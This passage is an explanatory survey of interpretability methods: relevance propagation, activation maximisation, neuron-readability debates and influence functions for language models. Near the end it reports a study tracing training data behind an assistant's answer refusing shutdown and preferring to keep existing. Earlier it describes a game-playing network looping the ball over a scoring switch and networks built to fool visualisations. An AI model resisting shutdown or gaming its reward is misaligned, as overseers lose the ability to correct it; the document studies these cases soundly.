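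relevance of Z = Z · (RA − A · sum of all RA in the row)

The rule comes from replacing softmax with its linear approximation at the current scores. It doesn't always preserve the total relevance. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive a total relevance of only 0.27.

Normalisation layers rescale a vector according to the spread of its own values. AttnLRP passes relevance straight through them, as if the scale were a fixed number. It does the same for activation functions in the feed-forward part, which early implementations of LRP for transformers left out, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Even with the extra rules, the calculation takes little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes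 a version of AttnLRP in a single backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient.

AttnLRP still did not account for the positions of the tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with models that add a position vector P to each token's vector E at the start. Relevance flows back to the sum of the two, so counting only the token's share loses P's share and violates conservation. The paper's method gives P its proportion of the relevance under the epsilon rule. Many recent models instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these, the method collects half the relevance of the rotated queries and half that of the rotated keys in each layer.

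The gains were mostly modest. On film reviews classified by LLaMA 2-7B, a language model from Meta, one perturbation score rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796. Relevance from positions alone scored 0.771, so position carries a good deal of information. In image transformers, the new method did worse than AttnLRP in half the tests that removed the most relevant parts first. Its final step keeps only positive contributions, so the scores a user sees may not add up to the output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

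Writing new rules for every kind of layer is slow, so Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP defines rules for the 47 basic operations that make up the layers, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software stores only the values it needs to compute the gradient. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division until it has gone far enough back through the network to recover the missing values. Its rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. On an image classifier called VGG, it scored 1.77 on a faithfulness test, against 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

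The backward pass can also stop before it reaches the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP this way to score attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. RelP (relevance patching) also stops at internal activations, and estimates how the output would change if one of them were swapped for its value on another input. It multiplies the change in the activation by a coefficient from the LRP rules, whereas older approximations use the plain gradient. In the horse network, removing the tag lowers h1 from 1.5 to 0.5 and h2 from 1.5 to 0. Both coefficients are 1, so h1 accounts for 1 of the 2.5 points lost and h2 for 1.5.

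### What heatmaps have exposed

The example of the horse network and its tag is based on a finding in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him.) The paper compares two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of local image features, for which LRP also has rules. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was strongest in the lower left corner, over a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

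The researchers then tested whether the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These interventions are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, but the researchers needed the heatmap to know what to test.

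The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, which left most pictures of aeroplanes with plain blue borders. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing a problem. They found the shortcut with a program that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few typical cases. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

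Heatmaps also showed how a network had learned to play a pinball video game. As training went on, relevance shifted from the flippers to a few high-scoring switches. The network nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely, and did not use the flippers at all.

More recent work has used relevance to change a model's answers. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, applied AttnLRP to models that answer questions about pictures and sounds. Most of the relevance went to text tokens, and this imbalance tended to be greatest when the answers were wrong. The researchers adjusted the keys and values as the models generated each token, to shift relevance towards the picture or sound. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, rose from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions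 about whether an object was in a picture. In a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. The improvement suggests that relevance tracks something these models depend on, but it doesn't validate the score of any single token, because the adjustment alters activations throughout the model.

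### How well the scores match deletion in transformers

You and colleagues compared LRP with leave-one-out deletion. They trained BERT, a transformer from 2018, to judge whether short film comments and longer reviews were positive, then hid one token at a time and measured how well the changes in the output correlated with each method's scores. AttnLRP's correlation was only 0.22 on the short comments and 0.25 on the long reviews. CP-LRP, an earlier version that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors, reached 0.52 and 0.26. For integrated gradients, both correlations were about zero.

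The authors trace part of the discrepancy to softmax. When the attention scores are large but similar, the weights look nearly even and the straight-line approximation shows little effect, even though removing one token could change the output a lot. Skipping softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

You and colleagues also found a fault in AttnLRP's rule for products, which halves the relevance at each multiplication. Suppose a network computes x1·x2·x3 with the values 2, 3 and 4, giving 24. If it multiplies the first two numbers first, they get 6 each and x3 gets 12. If it multiplies the last two first, x1 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Deletion gives 24 to all three in both cases. The order of multiplication doesn't change the answer, so there seems to be no reason for it to change the explanation. To check whether this matters outside arithmetic, they built two small attention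 networks without softmax that computed exactly the same function in different orders. The correlation between AttnLRP's scores for the two networks was 0.79, when it should have been 1.

The low correlations with deletion are harder to interpret. In another test, You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, either from the most relevant down or from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the two effects. A larger gap means the ranking separates important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly. On the long reviews, the gap was 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, but only 3.14 for a ranking by leave-one-out deletion. If two words in a review support the same verdict, deleting either alone may change little, so single deletions will underrate both. AttnLRP may therefore still rank tokens well, even though it is a poor estimate of the effect of deleting one token.

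Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, found a clear advantage for LRP with the same kind of test. Their models identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two of them, versions of Cell2Sentence, are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, and the third, scGPT, is a transformer built for cell data. The researchers removed genes in order of relevance from both ends and measured the gap:

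| Method | Cell2Sentence, 410 million weights | Cell2Sentence, 2 billion weights | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, better set of rules | 1.283 | 1.085 | 5.140 |
| LRP, other set of rules | 1.198 | 0.945 | 4.948 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

The team chose LRP's rules using this same test, which would normally bias the result in LRP's favour, but LRP would have come first with either set of rules. Gradient times input, which exactly matches LRP's basic rule in the horse network, did worse than a random order in both language models, so the special rules for transformers make a large difference.

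A score can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the world outside it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also simulated cells with 128 genes, so they knew which genes regulated which, and trained a model to predict what happens when an experimenter alters one gene. When they removed the model's information about the altered gene, the changes in its predictions agreed well with the LRP scores for that information (a rank correlation of 0.81). But relevance traced back to the genes recovered the true regulatory links only slightly better than chance, and did not show whether one gene raised or lowered another. The model predicted many expression values badly, so it may never have learned those links, in which case no faithful attribution could have revealed them.

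### What a heatmap leaves out

In the horse network, the shape's relevance is 0 because its contributions of 0.5 through h1 and −0.5 through h2 cancel out. A heatmap would leave the shape blank, as it would for a network that ignored the shape. A blank area can therefore mean either that the network did not use that part of the input or that the part's effects cancelled out on this input.

A heatmap also gives each part of the input a single number, even when the parts matter only in combination. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied pairs of closely related immune cell types that share two marker genes. They used an extension of LRP that follows relevance through groups of genes to separate what the shared markers contributed by themselves from what they contributed in combination with other genes. Nearly all the markers' relevance to telling the two types apart came from these combinations.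 An ordinary heatmap could therefore highlight a marker without showing that its relevance depended on other genes.

A heatmap also does not show which features of the marked region the network used. If it highlights a horse's head, the network may have learned the outline of the ears, the texture of the mane or just the colour brown. Relevance scores for the Cell2Sentence models are similarly ambiguous. The models' input lists the most active genes first, and relevance was concentrated near the start of the list. The models may have learned to favour early positions regardless of which genes were there, or the most active genes may be the most informative ones. The relevance scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

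## What kind of input does a neuron or class respond to most?

Heatmaps mark regions of an input without identifying the features in them that mattered. Activation maximisation approaches the problem from the other side. It searches for the input that makes a chosen unit or class score as high as possible, so that a person can look at the result and see what it contains. (Most researchers in this area call a hidden unit a neuron.)

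The easiest way to find what a neuron or class responds to most is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activation. But the collection contains only what people photographed, and some things always appear together in it. Suppose every photograph with a tag (x2) also has a horse in it. The photographs with the highest activation for h2 = ReLU(2·x2 − x1) will then all show horses, even though a horse's shape (x1) lowers h2. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, argue that constructing the input from scratch can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause.

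### Climbing the gradient

Erhan and colleagues framed this as an optimisation problem in 2009. If a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, the aim is to find

x* = the x that maximises a(x)

The search usually starts from random noise. As with counterfactuals, it changes the input and not the weights, using one forward and one backward pass per step:

new x = x + η · (gradient of a with respect to x)

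Here η is the step size. The search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the overall size of the input, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by scaling up the input.

In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to the classes of a large image classifier. They maximised

(score of the class) − λ · (sum of the squared pixel values)

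and used the score before softmax. Softmax probabilities are a poor target because they depend on the other classes too. If "horse" scores 2 and the only other class scores 0, the probability of "horse" is 0.88. Lowering the other score to −5 raises it to 0.999 without making the picture any more horse-like.

The horse network's inputs are limited to values between 0 and 1, so its maxima are easy to find:

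| Target | Highest value | Where | What the picture contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | (1, 1) | A full horse shape and a full tag |
| h2 | 2 | (0, 1) | A tag and no horse |
| f | 3 | Every point with x2 = 1 | A full tag and any amount of horse |

The last row is awkward because the result depends on where the search starts. Where h2 is active, f = 3·x2, so the gradient is 0 for the shape and 3 for the tag. A search that starts at (0.2, 0.3) therefore raises only the tag and ends at (0.2, 1). At (0.75, 0.3), h2 is inactive and f = x1 + x2, so with a step size of 0.1 the first two steps raise both inputs. Then h2 becomes active, only the tag keeps rising, and the search ends at (0.95, 1). Both final pictures score 3, although the first has almost no horse in it and the second has a nearly perfect one.

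Adding Simonyan and colleagues' penalty makes (0, 1) the best input, because the shape increases the penalty without increasing the response. A preference for realistic pictures, learned from photographs in which tags always come with horses, would make (1, 1) the best input instead. In both cases the tag appears because the network responds to it, while any horse comes from the starting point or from whatever the researcher added to the search.

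A search can also get stuck at its starting point. At (0.75, 0.3), the sum inside h2 is −0.15, so h2 and its gradient are both 0 and the input never changes. Maximising this sum before ReLU is applied avoids the problem.

### Why the raw picture is noise

On a real image classifier, plain gradient ascent produces an image that looks like television static but has a very high activation. As with adversarial examples, tiny changes to thousands of pixel values add up to a large change in the score. Activation maximisation lacks the distance term that ties a counterfactual search to a real photograph. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the gradient also tends to be especially large for fine, rapidly varying patterns, which natural images contain relatively little of.

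Every remedy restricts the search. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty discourages extreme pixel values, and other penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths the picture. Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small amount before each forward pass. A pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel loses its effect when the image moves, while an eye or a wheel still produces a response.

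A third remedy, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined with the others in 2017, describes the image as a sum of waves. The search adjusts the strength and position of each wave (its Fourier parameters) instead of the pixels. Giving the broad waves larger steps helps suppress fine noise. Zhu and Cangelosi write that the wave form does this inherently, but the change of coordinates can't be the whole reason, because with plain gradient ascent and the same step size for every wave, the search would produce exactly the same images as before. If the program multiplies each wave by a factor s when it builds the image, each step along that wave changes the image by s² times as much. With s equal to 1 divided by the frequency, a wave that repeats ten times across the picture changes 100 times more slowly than one that repeats once.

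MACO, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, fixes the strength of every wave in the image at its typical value in natural images and lets the search change only where the peaks fall. The picture then has a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, whatever it depicts.

The most realistic results come from learned priors. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator network to turn a short list of numbers into an image, then searched over those numbers. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator. The search can therefore reach only images the generator can make, which mostly look like photographs. VITAL (2025) pushes the image's activations in the intermediate layers towards the statistics of activations on real photographs, without using a generator. It also uses relevance scores to concentrate on the features that matter for the target.

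Zhu and Cangelosi used only random transformations and Fourier parameters to obtain recognisable pictures from four image classifiers after 1,000 steps each. All four gave red and black spots for "ladybird". In MobileNet, a small network, pictures for units in the early layers contained edges and fine textures, those for the middle layers contained honeycombs and spirals, and those for later layers contained fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Pictures from a transformer were more diffuse. The progression in MobileNet suggests that a network builds objects out of simple parts, but this interpretation rests on Zhu and Cangelosi's own descriptions of the pictures.

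Stronger priors make pictures easier to recognise, but they also make it harder to tell which features come from the network and which from the prior. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes this point about brain research. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts activity across the human cortex from video. Bladon and Bent searched for images that would maximise its prediction for a region known to respond to faces. They used only Fourier parameters and a mild penalty, and still got eyes, noses and jaw lines in all five runs. These images are better evidence about TRIBE v2 than a much clearer face from a generator trained on photographs, because the generator might have supplied the face itself.

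### Searching for text

Gradient ascent changes the input in small steps, which works for pixel values but not for text, because tokens are discrete. A search could instead adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, but it would usually end at a vector that matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest token's vector may lose most of the activation.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar published a method in 2024 that changes whole tokens instead. It starts with random prompts and looks for ones that maximise

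(activation of the unit) + λ · (average log-probability of the tokens)

The second term rewards text that the language model considers likely, so it serves the same purpose as an image prior. One backward pass estimates how much each possible replacement, at each position, would change this total. The estimates are linear and can be badly wrong for a jump from one token to another, so the program samples some of the more promising replacements, runs a forward pass on each altered prompt, and keeps the best. It does this for several values of λ at once. The prompts range from gibberish with very high activation at low λ to readable text with lower activation at high λ, and a reader can look for what they have in common.

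### What a maximum leaves out

A unit that computes ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2) has the same maximum as h1, a value of 2 at (1, 1), so a picture of its maximum would be identical to the one for h1. But on the input (0, 1), a tag with no horse, h1 has an activation of 1 and the other unit has an activation of 0, because h1 responds to either feature alone while the other unit needs both. A better picture would not reveal this difference, since the two units differ only away from the maximum.

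Maxima can also lie far outside the range of ordinary inputs. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, the optimised image raised the predicted activity of the face region to 0.339, while the one photograph of a face they tested reached 0.080 and the one line drawing 0.039. The best image for a target may not even be specific to it. An image optimised for the early visual region V3 had a stronger predicted effect on its neighbour V4 than on V3 itself, although the search penalised activity elsewhere in the cortex.

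The clearest face that Bladon and Bent produced, with a well-defined eye, brow, nose and mouth, did not have the highest activation score. When they allowed colour, the score rose slightly, from 0.339 to 0.343, but the image acquired a pink and green tint and a layer of fine texture. They recommend looking at several runs and choosing by eye. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of runs that they judged themselves, and the target was a predicted brain region, not a unit in a classifier. They also don't dwell on a drawback of choosing by eye, which is that it favours pictures that match what people expect. This makes the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

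Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, asked whether the pictures produced by activation maximisation are related to how a network processes photographs. They first built networks designed to mislead, adding a small circuit that distinguished synthetic pictures from natural ones and sent the two along different routes. The unit still responded to photographs as before, but activation maximisation produced whatever picture the researchers had chosen.

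Such a circuit has to be built deliberately, so the more important experiment used an ordinary image classifier. The researchers compared the activations for synthetic pictures of a class, layer by layer, with those for photographs of the same class. If the network processed both in the same way, their activations should have been about as similar as those for two photographs of that class. They were far less similar through much of the network, and reached that level only towards the output. The network can therefore give the same answer for a synthetic picture of a horse and a photograph of one while processing them differently.

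Geirhos and colleagues also proved that researchers can reliably predict a unit's behaviour on other inputs from its maximum only if the unit belongs to a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. The proof doesn't show that the pictures are usually wrong, so a researcher can still use one as a hypothesis and test it on real photographs. Real photographs may be the better aid, since people predicted a unit's responses better with them than with synthetic pictures.

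A polysemantic unit, which responds strongly to several unrelated things, causes a different problem. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two numbers, the evidence for a cat's face and the evidence for the front of a car. A search that starts with slightly more evidence for the cat will maximise that evidence and leave the evidence for the car unchanged. Someone who sees only the resulting picture will conclude that the unit detects cats. Repeating the search from different starting points helps. Olah and colleagues also added a term that rewards differences within a set of pictures, and a method by Nguyen and colleagues produces a separate picture for each group of images that activate the unit. None of these methods can show that every maximum has been found.

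### Are most neurons readable after all?

The cat-and-car unit is a real neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and it helped persuade many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. On this view, a researcher first has to separate the concepts mixed together in the activations, often by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set.

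In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of that early evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He now thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

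Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that grow new branches during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

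Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for a weak activation and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The strongest activations, like synthetic maxima, can therefore make a neuron look more selective than it is on ordinary inputs.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same article quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand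 less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Even a perfect audit of single neurons would not resolve Hilton's concern, because researchers could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much the combinations matter.

Other work supports the narrower claim that neurons are reasonable units to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation needs no more neurons than it would sparse-autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested one model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token in part of every layer, and the loss rose by just 2.9%.

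*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed was about twenty times higher. Even if the neurons in larger models are just as readable, a reader may have far more of them to read for each token.

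In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect in both cases. An automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention "John", and activation maximisation could easily miss it too, because it searches only for inputs that activate a neuron.

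## How do influence functions trace behaviour to training data?

Leave-one-out retraining is the direct way to find out which training photographs made the horse network rely on the tag. It means removing one photograph, retraining the network and seeing how its answer changes, then doing the same for every other photograph. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate the result from a single trained model using the influence function, which statisticians had known since the 1970s but had rarely applied to machine learning.

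### Giving one example extra weight

Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. Koh and Liang give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training would instead minimise

R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights must satisfy

∇R(θ) + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0

(The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights.) If ε changes, the weights have to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

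H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ)

Most people care about a particular answer, the query, more than about the weights. If q(θ) is a number measured on the query, such as its loss, the chain rule adds one more factor:

influence of z on q = −∇q(θ) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

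Removing z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

The minus sign reflects that training moves weights against the gradient. If q is the loss on the query, a negative influence means that more weight on z would lower this loss, so z helped. In other papers, q is the log-probability of the answer, so helpful examples have positive influence. Anyone reading a list of influential examples needs to know which convention it follows.

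The training gradient is large when the model still fits z badly, which is why outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have high influence. The query gradient shows which weights matter to the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. The loss curves steeply in directions where moving the weights would raise the loss on many other examples, so z can move the weights only a little that way, but it can move them a long way in directions that few other examples constrain.

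Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier on the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included only 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. After the researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, the classifier made mistakes on many children in the test set. Its weight for "child" did not look suspicious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for one misclassified child as the next most influential patients.

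### An example with three numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts the same number for every input. Minimising the loss (θ − y)²/2 over the values 1, 1 and 4 sets θ to their mean, 2. The gradient of the loss on the 4 is 2 − 4 = −2. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H is also 1. The influence of the 4 on θ is −1·(−2) = 2, and the estimated effect of removing it is −1/3 × 2 = −2/3. Retraining on only the two 1s moves θ to 1, a change of −1.

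Removing y from n values with mean m changes the mean by (m − y)/(n − 1), while the influence estimate of that change is (m − y)/n. The true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, a factor of 1.5 for three values and about 1.001 for 1,000.

The gap arises because removing the 4 also removes its share of the curvature. The loss on the other two values, still divided by 3, has a curvature of 2/3, but the influence function uses the original curvature of 1. Dividing the estimate of −2/3 by 2/3 gives exactly −1.

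The same example shows what the sign of an influence means. Suppose the query has a true value of 1, so the gradient of its loss at θ = 2 is 1. The influence of the 4 on this loss is 2, so extra weight on the 4 would make the prediction worse. The influence of each 1 is −1, so extra weight on either would make the prediction better.

### Why nobody inverts the Hessian of a large model

A model with p weights has a Hessian H with p² entries, and inverting it takes roughly p³ operations. For 52 billion weights, the matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang avoid constructing this matrix by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the query gradient iteratively. They then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. But each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate result can take thousands of iterations.

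Neural networks also violate the assumptions of the derivation. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and there may be no single minimum. In the horse network, doubling both weights into h1 and halving the weight from h1 to f leaves every score unchanged. The loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse even at a minimum.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction. The score then estimates the effect of training the finished model a little more on z, with penalties that keep its weights and outputs close to what they were. This may differ from the effect of retraining from scratch.

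**Leaving the correction out.** The cheapest substitute replaces the inverse Hessian with nothing, which leaves the dot product of two gradients. For the photograph (0.5, 1), the gradient of the horse network's score with respect to its six weights is

(0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5)

The first two numbers belong to the weights into h1, the next two to the weights into h2 and the last two to the weights into f. Now suppose the training data included three simple photographs, each pushing its own score up or down with the same force. Their gradients give these results:

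| Training photograph | Label | Effect on the query's score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse without a tag (1, 0) | Horse | 2 | 0.53 |
| Horse with a tag (1, 1) | Horse | 7.5 | 0.94 |
| Tag without a horse (0, 1) | Not horse | −6.5 | −0.93 |

The third column is the change in the score per unit of step size. The tagged horse raises the score almost four times as much as the untagged one. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so an example does not rank highly just because its gradient is large.

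TracIn adds up such dot products over the course of training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal version that credits an example with every fall in the query's loss at the steps that used it. If each step uses one example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss. The practical version computes

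sum over saved checkpoints of (step size) · ∇L(z) · ∇L(query)

Here a positive score means the example helped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that relying on a few checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also matters. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled pictures, it flagged more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th. Gradients are small by the end of training, and a single checkpoint from the middle matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did.

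TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. If the training data contain two copies of a photograph, removing one may change nothing, in which case leave-one-out retraining assigns no influence to either copy. TracIn assigns influence to both, because each lowered the loss when the model trained on it.

**Splitting the matrix into small factors.** K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the correction but simplifies it. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the signal that returns to it in the backward pass. K-FAC assumes that activations and returning signals are statistically independent, so that it can average them separately:

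curvature of the layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A describes how the layer's input activations vary together, and S does the same for the gradients passed back to the layer. The symbol ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ S is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so A and S can be inverted separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each.

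EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) improves on this with little extra computation. It takes the main directions of variation from A and S, then uses actual gradients to measure the curvature along each direction. This corrects some of the error from assuming independence. A program can fit these matrices once and reuse them for every query.

**Shrinking the gradients.** TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, makes the problem small enough to solve directly:

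1. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. Each example's gradient then takes the place of the input in a logistic regression, a much simpler model.
2. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to get a far shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. It applies a standard formula for removing one example from a logistic regression, which now requires the inverse of only a small matrix.
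4. It averages the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs.
5. It moves every score towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that an answer depends on few examples.

The standard formula includes a denominator that makes the same kind of correction as n/(n − 1). Park and colleagues found that it had little effect and dropped it.

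If the random matrix shortens the gradients too much, influential examples may no longer stand out from irrelevant ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses a setting in which shortening the gradients from d numbers to k scales an example's influence on itself by about k/d, and the bound on its influence on unrelated examples by the square root of k/d. Shortening the gradients to a hundredth of their original length therefore reduces an example's influence on itself about a hundredfold, but the bound only about tenfold.

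*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to the training data of large language models with a method called TrackStar. TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few extreme weights do not dominate. It then reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers, applies a small curvature matrix and scales the result to length 1. The influence is the dot product of two such lists, one for the training passage and one for the query. Without the scaling, long irrelevant passages often rank highest because they have large gradients. The curvature matrix also reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.

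An influence function is calculated only at the final weights, as if they had settled. Suppose the model for 1, 1 and 4 starts at θ = 0 and takes one gradient step with step size 0.5, which brings it to θ = 1. With extra weight ε on the 4, the same step would bring it to 1 + 2ε, so the true rate of change is 2. The influence function at θ = 1 gives 3, because it assumes that the model has finished adjusting to the extra weight.

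Two methods calculate how changing a training example's weight affects the whole training run. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues published in 2024, divides training into a few stretches and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, which lets it use a formula for each stretch. It approximates the curvature with EK-FAC. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, applies the chain rule backwards through every step of training, replaying the run from saved checkpoints to recover the model parameters it needs. Its derivative is exact for one run with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples. The derivative still describes only a tiny change in an example's weight, so if the three-number model trained until it settled, MAGIC would also estimate −2/3 for removing the 4.

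### What influence showed in language models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, much larger than any models previously studied with influence functions. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential training texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. One was about a struggling coalition government in Israel. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a crew must leave the computer Hal behind, and a story about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert.

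The larger models showed the same shift towards meaning on other queries. For a word problem about selling clips to friends, the smallest model's list included a court case about the clips on a lift, while the largest model's included worked calculations. The researchers also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts that influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

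Most answers did not depend on a handful of texts. For the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. No text reached that level in the eight queries plotted for the largest model. Famous quotations were an exception, because their most influential texts contained the quotation itself.

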